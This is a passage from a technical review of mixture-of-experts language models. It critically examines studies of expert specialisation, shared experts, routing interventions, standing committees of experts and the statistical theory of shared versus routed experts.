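| Mixtral 8x7B | none | 8 (2) | 14,336 |
| gpt-oss-20b | none | 32 (4) | 2,880 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | none | 64 (8) | 1,024 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 1 | 64 (4) | 1,536 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 2 | 64 (6) | 1,536 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | none | 128 (8) | 768 |

The trend with sparsity could equally be a trend with expert size. Herbst and colleagues compare Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth. But Mixtral's experts are also nearly nineteen times as wide as Qwen's.

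The method may also be biased towards MoE models. Each concept's score comes from the best of 1,024 experts in OLMoE, but from the best of only 32 FFNs in OLMo-7B, one per layer. Herbst and colleagues also test each expert only on the tokens that the router sends to it, and do not describe rebalancing the examples and non-examples afterwards. If 95% of an expert's tokens were examples of the concept, a probe that always predicted "yes" would get an F1 score of 0.97, compared with 0.67 on the balanced tokens of a dense model. Picking the best-scoring expert would tend to select such lopsided cases, and a model with more experts would have more of them. The router's sorting of tokens could therefore explain some of the neurons' apparent cleanness.

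An expert with 1,024 neurons could have 1,024 functions, even if each neuron had only one. Herbst and colleagues go from specialised neurons to specialised experts by assuming that the router sends each expert related inputs, so that its neurons have related functions.

Herbst and colleagues then tested experts directly, using a language model to label every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels scored above 0.8 when a second language model used them to recognise passages in which the expert was highly active. One OLMoE expert continues chemical and biological suffixes, and another closes brackets in LaTeX. A Qwen3 expert deals with the administrative geography of Iran. They describe such experts as fine-grained task specialists rather than specialists in a broad subject or in particular tokens.

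One test of whether the labels describe what experts do used new sentences written from the labels of 30 OLMoE experts, 20 for each. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", the expert should run on the last "the" and promote "room". Usually the expert was either the largest contributor to the target word or among the eight largest. Being among the eight largest is weak evidence, because OLMoE runs exactly eight experts per token, so any selected expert that helps the target at all qualifies. On sentences written for other experts, the expert stayed idle in 80% of cases. An OLMoE expert picked at random would be idle on 87.5% of tokens, so this control doesn't show unusual selectivity. But the experts reliably ran where their labels predicted, which supports the labels as descriptions of one thing an expert does, without ruling out others.

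Herbst and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and compared the words that an expert promotes with the layer's average. In the late layers of OLMoE, scores were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. But subdividing categories cannot lower their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so finer clusters should give higher scores whatever the experts do. They also describe a score of 0.4 as a strong bias towards a narrow set of tokens. However, an expert can reach that score with a clear preference that is not narrow. It would score about 0.40 if it promoted only words from a part of the vocabulary that normally receives 40% of the probability, and kept them in the layer's usual proportions.

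Of the three models with labelled experts, only ERNIE-4.5 has shared experts. Its labels scored lower and less consistently than those of Qwen3-30B-A3B. If shared experts made routed experts specialise more cleanly, we might expect ERNIE's labels to score higher and more consistently, although ERNIE also has half as many experts, each twice as wide.

### What gets an expert selected

Lasy and colleagues examined what causes an expert to be selected and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The 20 features that best predicted an expert's selection were spread over an average of 11.3 of about 50 clusters of meaning in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. Features from one coherent subject would occupy 1 cluster, and features chosen at random would occupy about 16.6.

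The difference from chance may be smaller than it looks, because the figure of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size. If five of the 50 clusters held half of the features, random selection would cover only about 13.4 clusters. On the other hand, the method assigns each feature to at most one expert. If an expert's best features are assigned to others, its list contains weaker ones instead, which may make the expert look more scattered than it is.

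Other results in the paper also support this. A classifier predicting expert selection in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b had an F1 score of 0.280 when it used only each token's strongest feature, and 0.789 when it used all 128 active features. When Lasy and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile through the model, most experts received tokens from each part roughly in proportion to its size, so few of them specialise in a broad type of text. However, an expert with a narrow role, such as closing brackets in any kind of text, could also produce this last result.

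Lasy and colleagues also used a method they call RouterInterp to turn the features, up to 45 per expert, into written descriptions. On their test of predicting expert selection, these descriptions scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, compared with 0.38 and 0.31 for descriptions from Herbst and colleagues' method. The advantage fits the idea that experts serve many micro-domains, but RouterInterp's descriptions were also designed to list many separate cases, which helps on a test that rewards coverage. A score of 0.49 still leaves much of the selection in gpt-oss-20b unexplained.

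Neither gpt-oss-20b nor OLMoE has shared experts. DeepSeek's designers could argue that these models' routed experts are so mixed because they also have to handle common material. Lasy and colleagues leave models with shared experts to future work, so the count of clusters can't yet show whether routed experts in those models are as mixed.

Both models run an eighth of their experts on each token, but OLMoE has twice as many experts per layer, each about a third as wide. Their averages are still close, at 10.8 and 11.3. This suggests that size doesn't strongly affect how scattered an expert's inputs are, but the evidence is weak because the models also differ in training data, the layer tested and the quality of their autoencoders.

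### How both findings can hold

The simplest explanation that reconciles these results is that an expert can apply one operation to unrelated inputs. For example, one of Herbst and colleagues' failed labels was for an expert in layer 11 of OLMoE that completes "i.e." from "i", "jungle" from "j" and "npr" in a web address from "n". It also adds the colon after a drive letter in a file path. The labelling model's examples were mostly "i.e.", so it described the expert as completing abbreviations. Abbreviations, web addresses and file paths would probably fall into different clusters of meaning, so the expert looks scattered when judged by its inputs. But it performs the same operation on all of them, which is to finish something from its first letter or two.

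An expert may also run in many situations but have a strong effect in only a few. If an expert had one strong effect and a dozen weak ones, Herbst and colleagues would give it a neat label because they look at its largest outputs, while Lasy and colleagues would find a high cluster count because they count every selection equally. Whether the expert has one function depends on how much the weak effects matter to the model's output.

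Some experts may do several jobs. Lasy and colleagues describe one that the router selects both for preprocessor directives in C and for herbs and spices. It seems unlikely that these share a common operation, though both tend to appear in lists. Zhou and colleagues found that different subjects use different neurons within the same expert, which is also consistent with one expert doing several jobs.

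One way to tell these cases apart, which neither group tried, would be to average an expert's weighted output separately for each of its 20 predictive features and compare the averages. Similar averages would indicate one operation with many triggers, and unrelated averages would indicate several operations.

### Does one expert do most of the work?

Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) conclude in *MoE Lens* that a single routed expert closely approximates the full set chosen for a token in DeepSeekMoE, which has 2 shared experts and runs 6 of 64 routed ones. In each layer, they compared the hidden state plus the output of the expert with the highest gate weight to the hidden state plus the combined output of all six. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was as high as 0.95 in some layers. Perplexity rose by only 5% when they ran one routed expert per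 token instead of six. These results seem to conflict with the idea that functions belong to combinations of experts, which implies that several of a token's experts should matter at once.

The cosine is much weaker evidence than it seems, because both vectors include the same hidden state. Suppose that the hidden state has length 10 and that each version of the expert output has length 2.3. Even if the two outputs pointed in completely unrelated directions, at right angles to each other and to the hidden state, the similarity would be

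$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 2.3^2} \approx 0.95.$$

The comparison should leave out the hidden state and use the expert outputs alone.

The perplexity test doesn't have this problem, but the 5% rise could have two explanations. The top expert may provide nearly all of the routed experts' contribution, or the routed experts may contribute little on these texts because the model relies mostly on its shared experts and attention. Running the model with no routed experts would show which explanation is right. If perplexity then rose by only 6%, even the top expert would hardly matter. The rise in perplexity may also exceed 5%, because the accompanying chart shows the logarithm of perplexity, and a 5% rise in the logarithm is a larger rise in perplexity itself.

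If the top expert dominates, that limits how evenly a function can be spread across the experts in a layer. Experts in different layers could still work in combination, since the top expert in one layer can depend on the output of an expert in an earlier layer.

### Experts that run together

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Specialization through Collaboration*, looked for such combinations in a DeepSeek model and Phi-MoE. They ran 2,812 exam questions in mathematics, computer science, physics, law and psychology through each model. For every question, they added up each expert's gate weights over all tokens, which gave a table $X$ of experts by questions. They then approximated it as

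$$X \approx D \cdot R.$$

Each column of $D$ is a group of experts, possibly from many layers, and $R$ records how strongly each question uses each group. The procedure was then repeated on $D$ to divide the groups into finer ones.

The groups concentrated on particular subjects more than individual experts did. A language model labelled some of the groups as handling, for example, mathematical calculation or key verbs. Tang and colleagues conclude that specialisation comes from experts activating together across layers.

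However, we should expect groups of experts to be more specialised than single experts even if every expert works independently. Suppose that two experts each run on 40% of mathematics tokens and 20% of law tokens. With equal amounts of text from each subject, 67% of the tokens each expert handles are mathematics. If their selections are independent within each subject, both run on 16% of mathematics tokens and 4% of law tokens, so 80% of the tokens they both handle are mathematics. Adding a third such expert raises this to 89%. The group is more specific because it combines three weak clues about the subject, not because the experts perform any function together. The same effect could explain why Ye and colleagues found multi-layer paths more meaningful than single experts.

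Adding up gate weights over a whole question also makes it hard to show that experts act together. An expert for digits and an expert for equals signs will both run often in mathematics questions, so they could end up in the same group without ever running on the same token.

Tang and colleagues used the groups to decide which experts to delete. Their method outperformed other pruning methods by 2.5% on average and removed up to half of the experts in some settings. The groups evidently help identify which experts the model can spare. This doesn't show that the remaining experts depend on each other, because a pruning rule can also work well by identifying experts that are important on their own.

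### Forcing an expert to run

A more direct test is to make a particular expert run where the router would not have picked it. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) did this with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has no shared experts. For each concept, they took a few typical words and found the expert in each layer that most often ranked first for those words. They then added a constant to that expert's router score while the model processed other text. The router still chose the other seven experts. Steering a layer does not change that layer's input, so any change in its output must come from the selected experts and their gate weights. It does change the hidden state that later layers receive.

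In one experiment, the colon of a Python type annotation was pushed towards the experts that usually handle colons in clock times. This raised the share of digits among the characters in the model's output from 8.7% to 79.2%. Without the intervention, the model went on to write types. Pushing the colon towards random experts gave 1.8% digits.

In another experiment, they identified the experts for religion from Chinese words and promoted them on 60 neutral English prompts. This made English religious words 7.1 times as likely as promoting random experts did, and 12.4 times as likely on a second, held-out word list. The probability was still only about 0.8%, and the model's text hardly changed. They suspect that digits persist because each digit makes another more likely, while religious words don't have this effect. Pushing only the first four generated tokens towards the clock-time experts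 raised the share of digits to 60%.

These experiments are some of the best evidence that experts have intrinsic functions. The experts associated with religion promoted religious words even when the prompt had nothing to do with religion, which would not be expected if their function depended entirely on the surrounding text.

However, the intervention used unnaturally high gate weights. An expert that ranks first normally has a weight of about 0.42, but the intervention raised this to 0.96. Athmaram and colleagues therefore repeated the religion test with smaller weights. At a nominal weight of 0.42, religious words were still 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model, but the increase on the second word list was no longer statistically significant. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. Random experts had no comparable effect at any weight, so the effect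 depends on which expert runs.

Promoting a concept's experts raised the likelihood of its words strongly for religion and money and weakly for law, but not reliably for the other six concepts tested (medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time). Promoting the experts for nature made religious words more likely and words about nature less likely. An expert can evidently rank first for a concept's words without making those words more likely.

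The effect also depended on many layers. Promoting only the few experts that a concept's Chinese and English words had in common made the concept's words 2 to 4 times as likely, while promoting experts across the whole middle band of layers made them 17 to 28 times as likely. In a separate test, removing one expert that the model had selected by itself caused no reliable loss specific to its concept. For religion, the difference from removing a comparable expert was 0.09 percentage points, well within the margin of error. These results suggest that the model handles a concept through experts in several layers, some of which shift the output in a recognisable direction on their own.

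In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has shared experts, promoting the religion experts made religious words only 0.2 times as likely as promoting random experts did. Athmaram and colleagues think this is because, with small experts and always-on shared ones, promoting any single expert would not concentrate a concept. But Qwen1.5-MoE also has shared experts, and religious words became 3.2 times as likely in that model. In OLMoE, which has no shared experts, they became only 1.3 times as likely.

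DeepSeek-V2-Lite's negative result may have a more mundane explanation in how the gate weights are scaled. Qwen3 rescales the gate weights of the selected experts to add up to one, but OLMoE doesn't, so the intervention raised OLMoE's total routed weight from about 0.4 to 0.98. Promoting the clock-time experts had no effect on digits in OLMoE until Athmaram and colleagues corrected for this. DeepSeek-V2-Lite may have the same problem if it also leaves its weights unscaled, as the original DeepSeekMoE does.

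### Varying the size of experts alone

None of these studies isolates the effect of granularity. That would require training several models with the same data and the same total and active parameters, varying only how finely the experts are divided, and then measuring what the experts do. No published experiment on language models appears to have done this.

The training half of this experiment has already been done. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) describes models that differ only in granularity, with total and active parameters held approximately constant. Loss was lowest with 16 of 256 experts active in a small model and 8 of 128 in a larger one, and rose slightly with finer division. Measuring specialisation in models like these would answer the question much more directly than comparing OLMoE with gpt-oss-20b.

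Chung and colleagues held the total size constant in their experiments on handwritten digits, but their search for a sufficient subset of experts would have succeeded almost as often by chance. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) compares two models of drawings, one with 5 active experts and one with 23. One of the 5 experts handled both faces and cats, while the 23 included separate experts for pencils at different angles and for different kinds of face. The argument about room predicts this result, but the evidence comes from looking at sample images for each expert, and the comparison doesn't hold the total number of parameters fixed.

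*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) uses a toy model with 100 artificial features and 10 experts, each with 10 dimensions. Experts that represented more features cleanly ran less often on arbitrary inputs, but much more often when one of those features was present. The inputs an expert is selected for can therefore match the features it represents. But these features have no meanings, so the model can't show whether features with related meanings end up in the same expert.

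In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak split experts as far as possible, down to single neurons. Their small language model has eight layers with 1,024 of these experts each. Each expert reads one number from the hidden state, transforms it, and adds a multiple of one fixed vector. They call these experts monosemantic by construction, but they also listed the ten words that each of the 8,192 experts promotes most, and only about 15% of the experts had words from a single clear category, such as European capitals or numbers. Another 8% turned one kind of input into another, such as verb stems into suffixes, and 12% mostly handled very common tokens and formatting marks. The remaining 65% were moderately polysemantic.

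Blocking some of the clear specialists changed the model's output. Blocking one expert for words about time made such words 34% less likely on suitable prompts, and blocking one for places made place names 23% less likely. Blocking a random expert changed nothing, but a random expert out of 1,024 would rarely have been active anyway. Blocking the chosen experts for numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts.

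A one-neuron expert has an intrinsic function in a strict mathematical sense, because its output always lies along the same line. Context can change only whether the expert runs, how strong its output is and, occasionally, the output's sign. Yet most of these functions did not fit a single category, so making an expert small is not enough to make its function coherent. Experts in ordinary models are also much larger. Even the narrow ones in Qwen3-30B-A3B have 768 neurons, enough to produce very different outputs in different contexts.

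## What common knowledge is and whether shared experts absorb it

The word "common" in DeepSeek's claim can mean at least three things. Knowledge may be universal, meaning that the model needs it on every token. For example, knowing how likely each word is in general helps with almost any prediction. Knowledge may instead be frequent, meaning that it helps on many tokens but not all. English grammar helps with much of the text in most training sets, but not with a table of numbers. Finally, a layer's contribution may be context-free, meaning that the layer adds the same vector for a given token whatever text surrounds it. It might, for instance, mark every "Paris" as the capital of France.

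None of these properties implies the others. The formula of benzene rarely comes up, but a layer could supply it the same way in every text. Working out which sense of a word the writer intends is useful on a large share of tokens, but the result depends entirely on context.

The architecture guarantees only that the shared expert runs on every token. The expert may still output almost nothing on most tokens, store rare facts, or treat "bank" differently in texts about rivers and texts about loans. Only a context-free contribution would rule out such contextual processing. Dai and colleagues' argument about redundancy is strongest for universal knowledge, since one copy can replace many. But if working out word senses from context is nearly universal, the same argument implies that the shared expert should do it.

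### One layer, many possible divisions

A layer's behaviour doesn't even determine what its shared experts contain. This follows from the layer's equations, and the argument below is an illustration rather than an experimental result. Let $H(\mathbf{u})$ be the summed output of the shared experts, $S$ the set of selected routed experts, and $G$ the sum of their gate weights. Choose any function $c(\mathbf{u})$ of the hidden state, add it to the shared part, and subtract it from every routed expert. The layer now adds

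$$\left[H(\mathbf{u}) + c(\mathbf{u})\right] + \sum_{i \in S} g_i\left[E_i(\mathbf{u}) - c(\mathbf{u})\right] = H(\mathbf{u}) + \sum_{i \in S} g_i E_i(\mathbf{u}) + (1-G)\,c(\mathbf{u}).$$

If the gate weights add up to one, as in DeepSeek-V3, the last term is zero and the layer's output does not change. Suppose the shared expert outputs 1, two routed experts output 4 and 2, and each routed expert has a gate weight of 0.5. The total is $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$. With $c = 10$, the shared expert outputs 11 and the routed experts output −6 and −8, so the total is still $11 - 3 - 4 = 4$.

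If the gate weights sum to $G$ rather than 1, the output changes by $(1-G)\,c(\mathbf{u})$. With gate weights of 0.2 each, $G$ is 0.4 and the same change raises the total by 6. The division between shared and routed experts is still not unique, because $G$ is a function of the hidden state, and adding $G(\mathbf{u})\,c(\mathbf{u})$ to the shared part instead of $c(\mathbf{u})$ leaves the output exactly as it was. In the original DeepSeekMoE, $G$ varies from token to token, and a small network may be unable to compute that product accurately, so the freedom to choose a different division is more theoretical there.

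The function $c$ can be any function, including one that depends heavily on context. Setting $c = -H$ empties the shared expert and gives every routed expert a full copy of its contents. The resulting layer makes the same predictions on every text, but it has maximum redundancy. Removing its shared expert would do no harm, whereas removing the shared expert from Dai and colleagues' model raised the loss sharply. Their test therefore measured how one trained model had divided the work, and another model with identical behaviour could have divided it differently. Such models can also differ in where the variation with context sits, because moving $c$ from one part of the layer to the other moves its variation too.

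In practice, training and limited capacity determine the division. Limited capacity favours storing $c$ in the shared expert, where one copy is enough. Training also favours the shared expert. If 256 routed experts are used evenly and their gate weights sum to one, each has an average gate weight of 1/256 over all tokens. A correction that helps equally on every token therefore has a gradient 256 times as large for the shared expert's output as for any single routed expert's. Optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients, so the difference in learning speed is probably much smaller.

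Both pressures favour putting universal knowledge in the shared expert, which supports Dai and colleagues' view. They are weaker for knowledge that is frequent but not universal, because a few routed experts can hold it if the router sends them the relevant tokens. Neither pressure separates context-free work from contextual work.

### Statistical theories of the shared part

*On DeepSeekMoE* gives a mathematical argument for shared experts. It assumes that the data come from a model with the same structure as the one a statistician fits to them. Given an input $x$, the output $y$ has the probability density

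$$f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \omega_i\, \pi\left(y \mid h_1(x,\kappa_i),\tau_i\right) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \text{Softmax}_i\left(\beta_i^{\top}x + b_i\right) \pi\left(y \mid h_2(x,\eta_i),\nu_i\right).$$

Here $\pi(y \mid \mu, \nu)$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\nu$. The shared experts $h_1$ have fixed weights $\omega_i$, while the weights of the routed experts $h_2$ depend on $x$. The statistician estimates the parameters by maximum likelihood from $n$ independent samples, using more experts than the true model contains. The parameters lie in a bounded set and the true experts are distinct. In the main analysis every routed expert gets some weight, and an appendix extends the analysis to sparse selection.

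The theorems describe how fast the error in each estimated expert shrinks as $n$ grows. The table shows these rates, omitting logarithmic factors, for the case where several fitted experts approximate one true expert.

| Gate | Kind of expert | Shared expert | Routed expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Non-linear network (GELU) | $n^{-1/4}$ | $n^{-1/4}$ |
| Softmax | Linear, slope only | $n^{-1/4}$ | $n^{-1/r}$ |
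| Normalised sigmoid, typical case | Non-linear network (GELU) | $n^{-1/4}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |

The number $r$ is 4 when two fitted experts approximate one true expert, 6 when three do, and at least 7 when more do. Shared experts therefore have an advantage only in the middle row, and only when at least three fitted experts approximate the same true one. With three, halving the error takes $2^4 = 16$ times as much data for a shared expert's slope and $2^6 = 64$ times as much for a routed expert's. This advantage disappears when the estimate includes the linear expert's constant term, because the rates for the whole expert are the same for shared and routed experts with two or three fitted experts.

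The paper's summary, that shared experts converge "significantly" faster than routed ones, is therefore much broader than the result. The experts in language models are non-linear networks, for which the theorem shows no difference in rate under softmax gates. Under DeepSeek-V3's kind of gate, routed experts converge faster in the case the paper describes as typical, where the fitted model approaches the closest available approximation to the true model rather than the true model itself.

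The theory also can't show that training makes routed experts specialise intrinsically, because it assumes that the true routed experts already have fixed functions and only concerns how quickly those functions can be estimated from data. It also assumes that the fitting procedure finds the best parameters, which language-model training does not guarantee. Finally, its formula mixes probability distributions instead of adding outputs. In that mixture, half of the data come from the shared part alone, so the shared and routed parts can be told apart from the data. In a transformer layer, the outputs are added before anything else happens, so the function $c$ can move freely between the shared and routed experts.

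The paper's language-model experiments are more directly useful because they compare small-expert models with and without shared experts, which Dai and colleagues' ablation does not do. Each model has 66 experts per layer. The router picks 8 of them when none are shared, or 6 when 2 others are shared and always run.

| Model size and gate | Perplexity without sharing | Perplexity with sharing | Benchmark average without sharing | Benchmark average with sharing |
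|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 million, softmax | 13.63 | 13.49 | 44.18% | 44.66% |
| 158 million, sigmoid | 13.61 | 13.42 | 44.30% | 44.42% |
| 679 million, softmax | 9.51 | 9.52 | 49.39% | 49.45% |
| 679 million, sigmoid | 9.46 | 9.49 | 49.85% | 49.95% |

Shared experts improved perplexity slightly in the smaller models and made it very slightly worse in the larger ones. Average benchmark scores rose in all four comparisons, but by less than half a percentage point. Differences this small could easily be chance variation between training runs. The models with shared experts took 70–80% of the training steps to reach the final benchmark average of the softmax model without them, so shared experts may speed up learning more than they improve the final result. If they removed a lot of redundancy from small-expert models, the gains would probably have been larger.

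*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the data come from an MoE model. It treats the relationship between input and output as an unknown function, and the experts as predictors that a router combines differently in different regions of the input space. In this account, shared experts extract structure that each routed expert would otherwise have to learn, so the routed experts only have to learn the remaining local variation.

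A simple regression illustrates the possible saving. Suppose that the input space has eight equally likely regions. In each region, the correct output is the sum of a common part with 100 unknown coefficients and a local part with 20. With noise of variance one, the expected squared error of a least-squares fit is about the number of coefficients divided by the number of samples. If there are 100,000 samples and each of eight routed experts learns everything about its own region, the error is

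$$\frac{120}{12{,}500} = 0.0096.$$

If a shared expert learns the common part from all the samples, the error falls to

$$\frac{100}{100{,}000} + \frac{20}{12{,}500} = 0.0026.$$

The saving depends on the regions having a common part that the shared expert can learn well. If that part is too complicated for a small shared expert but easy for each routed expert to approximate within its own region, it may be better to leave it to the routed experts.

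This account supports part of DeepSeek's reasoning but doesn't establish that trained routed experts become specialists. The analysis doesn't model the joint training of experts and router, which He and colleagues consider too entangled to analyse directly. It assumes the experts come from an unspecified training procedure and bounds how far each one is from a fixed target function. Those targets could still be broad. In the regression, the error would be the same whether a routed expert's 20 local coefficients described one coherent task or several unrelated ones.

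The common part is also a function of the input, which in a transformer is the hidden state. Under the theory, a rule for adjusting every word to its context would therefore count as common structure and belong to the shared expert.

### Copying a dense layer into experts

An experiment with a dense model provides some evidence that an always-active part is useful. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) tests whether sparse MoE layers can approximate the FFNs of dense transformers. Boix-Adsera recorded the inputs and outputs of an FFN in the middle of Pythia-70M, a small language model, on about 4 million tokens of Wikipedia text. He then trained MoE layers, in which each routed expert was a single neuron, to reproduce the outputs (distillation).

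In one comparison, every student had 256 active neurons, but the number of shared neurons varied. With no shared neurons, the student left 2.97% of the variance in the original outputs unexplained. This fell to 2.5% with 64 shared neurons and 2.28% with 128. Sharing half of the active neurons therefore reduced the unexplained variance by about 23%.

The student without a shared part could in principle have done at least as well, because its router could have learned to pick the same 128 neurons every time. Boix-Adsera points out that the shared version is strictly less expressive, and suggests that it does better because it is easier to train. This fits the argument about gradients, in which a network learns some of the layer's work more easily without routing because that work is useful on so many tokens.

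The experiment doesn't show what the shared neurons learned. They could have reproduced a context-free part of the original layer or a contextual adjustment that most tokens need. The comparison covers only one layer of one very small model. Copying a trained layer is also easier than training a language model from scratch, where the hidden states change as the experts learn.

The same paper shows by construction that routed experts can have intrinsic functions without a shared expert. In the construction, every hidden state is a combination of at most $k$ vectors from a fixed dictionary of nearly perpendicular vectors. Each dictionary vector has its own one-neuron expert, and the router selects the experts whose vectors are present. Each selected expert applies the desired linear function to its own vector, and the sum of their outputs approximates that function on the whole hidden state.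 Each expert therefore does the same job in every context. Training is not guaranteed to find this arrangement.

### The standing committee

If shared experts absorbed everything that different subjects have in common, the routed experts ought to differ a lot from subject to subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, report the opposite. They find a small group of routed experts, which they call a standing committee, that receives much of the routing weight in every subject. (This is a different group from Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, who studied the geometry of routing.)

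They tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 2 shared experts and runs 6 of 64 routed ones, along with Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE, which have no shared experts. They used exam questions from MMLU and grouped its 57 subjects into nine domains, such as mathematics, law and business, and the humanities. For each question they recorded the router's weights at the last token of the prompt, then averaged them by domain. An expert became a candidate for the committee if it ranked among the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains, where $k$ is the number of experts the model runs. They kept the candidates with the best trade-offs between a high average rank and a steady rank.

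The top experts were almost the same in every domain. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the average Jaccard similarity between two domains' top-six sets was 0.867, or about 5.6 experts in common. Qwen3-30B-A3B had the same average and OLMoE had 0.874, or roughly 7.4 and 7.5 experts in common out of 8. So there is no sign that the shared experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite made its routed experts more specific to a subject, although comparing three such different models can't isolate the effect of sharing.

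Wang, Xu and colleagues also report that committees of one to four experts took between 20.4% and 70.5% of the routing weight in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. By their layer-by-layer figures, the committee took more than half of the weight in 10 of 26 layers in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 5 of 48 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and none of 16 in OLMoE, although they describe it in their abstract as consistently taking the majority.

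Even 70.5% may be less remarkable than it sounds. The paper describes using the router's weights for all experts, but its numbers suggest that the calculation kept only the top $k$. The evidence is in the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that the paper uses to show how concentrated the weights are. If $k$ of $E$ experts shared all the weight equally, the coefficient would already be

$$1 - \frac{k}{E},$$

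or 0.875 for OLMoE, 0.906 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.938 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The reported averages are only slightly higher, at 0.896, 0.921 and 0.947. The paper takes Qwen's higher value as a sign that larger pools of experts amplify the dominance of a few, but running a smaller fraction of the experts would produce the same ordering.

On this reading, a committee's share should mostly reflect how many of the top six places it fills. The figures for DeepSeek-V2-Lite fit this prediction well.

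| Experts in committee | Number of layers | Share of routing weight | Share if six experts were weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20.4–23.6% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 10 | 31.5–46.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 8 | 44.3–60.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 3 | 65.5–70.5% | 66.7% |

The main finding is therefore that the same experts rank highly in every domain, not that a few of them dominate the rest of the active set. Routing weight also excludes the shared experts, so 70.5% of the routing weight isn't 70.5% of the layer's output.

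The committee's membership is less stable than its name suggests. When Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis of OLMoE with $k = 6$ instead of 8, only 39% of the original members remained. With $k = 4$ it was 17%, and with 12 or 16 it was below 30%. They conclude that the core is not an artefact of one setting, but these losses suggest that it depends heavily on how it is defined.

### Frequent selection and common function

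Recording the last token of each prompt makes steady selection likely for reasons unrelated to subject knowledge. Multiple-choice prompts usually end in the same way, such as with "Answer:", and the model must always choose an option next. Since similar hidden states get similar router scores, the same experts would rank highly even if routing in the middle of the questions varied a lot. Averaging over a domain also hides variation. An expert that runs on 60% of the questions in every domain will look completely steady, though those questions may have something specific in common.

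For the same reason, the study gives little support to its own suggestion that load balancing works against a natural tendency to centralise. A balance loss counts every token, so six experts could handle the end of nearly every exam question and still receive only their even share of all text.

A committee member could do the same thing in every domain, such as preparing the model to output a letter from A to D. Its function would then be common, and it would be intrinsically specialised in a task that occurs in all nine domains. It could instead contribute chemical knowledge to chemistry questions and legal knowledge to law questions, in which case only its selection would be constant. The router's weights are the same in both cases.

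Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the committee handles the common functions of reasoning and grammar, while other experts supply subject knowledge. They listed tokens that repeatedly activated the same committee member in at least three domains, and found words such as "which", "what" and "suppose", question marks, and common words such as "the" and "in". Technical terms were spread over many experts. But a frequent token can go to the same expert in every domain because routing depends strongly on the token, as it does in OpenMoE, and an expert's selection for "suppose" is not evidence that it controls a chain of reasoning. The case study also covers only OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, neither of which has shared experts, so it provides no evidence about what the committee does in a model that has them. The researchers acknowledge that they made no interventions.

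Comparing a committee member's average outputs in different domains would help to show whether it performs the same function in each or is merely used often. Comparing committee members' outputs with those of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's shared experts would show whether the two groups duplicate each other.

What the finding means for DeepSeek's claim depends on the meaning of "common". Handling the format of exam questions is common to all nine domains, but it isn't universal, because most text contains no exam questions. Leaving this work to routed experts is efficient, since a shared expert would have to reserve space for it even while processing novels and source code. The standing committee is therefore compatible with shared experts absorbing universal knowledge, but much harder to reconcile with the expectation that, once a model has shared experts, its routed experts will divide the remaining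 work by subject.

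## Whether shared experts take over contextual processing

Shared experts take the hidden state as input for every token, so context can affect their output as well as that of the routed experts. He and colleagues, like many others, describe the layer as an always-active shared part plus an "input-dependent" routed part, which makes it sound as though context could affect only the routed part. Under what could be called the takeover hypothesis, the shared experts do most of the processing that varies with context, while the routed experts add small corrections or something tied to the token.

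The hypothesis is somewhat plausible because a shared expert learns from every token during training. A contextual rule that helps in most texts, such as one for telling the noun "watch" from the verb, is therefore easiest to learn there. Some shared experts are also large. The one in Qwen1.5-MoE, an early Alibaba model, has 5,632 intermediate entries, as many as the model's four active routed experts combined.

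Limited capacity is a reason to doubt that shared experts take over contextual processing. DeepSeek-V3 has one shared expert and 256 routed ones, and a single expert can't store all the model's information about both rivers and loans. Contextual processing that draws on a lot of stored knowledge must therefore involve the routed experts or other parts of the model. Shared experts could more plausibly take over contextual rules that are useful nearly everywhere.

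### A test based on variance

To test the hypothesis, one could take a single token, such as "bank", and record what a layer adds to its hidden state in many contexts. Let $H$ be the shared experts' output, $R$ the routed experts' output after gating, and $F = H + R$ their sum. Then

$$\text{Var}(F) = \text{Var}(H) + \text{Var}(R) + 2\,\text{Cov}(H, R).$$

For vectors, the variance is the mean squared distance from the average output, and the covariance is the mean dot product of the two parts' deviations from their averages. For example, if the shared variance were 6, the routed variance 2 and the covariance 1, the total would be $6 + 2 + 2 = 10$. Splitting the covariance equally would then assign $(6+1)/10 = 70\%$ of the variation to the shared experts and 30% to the routed ones.

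A constant vector in the shared output has no effect on these figures, which is the test's main advantage over removing the shared experts.

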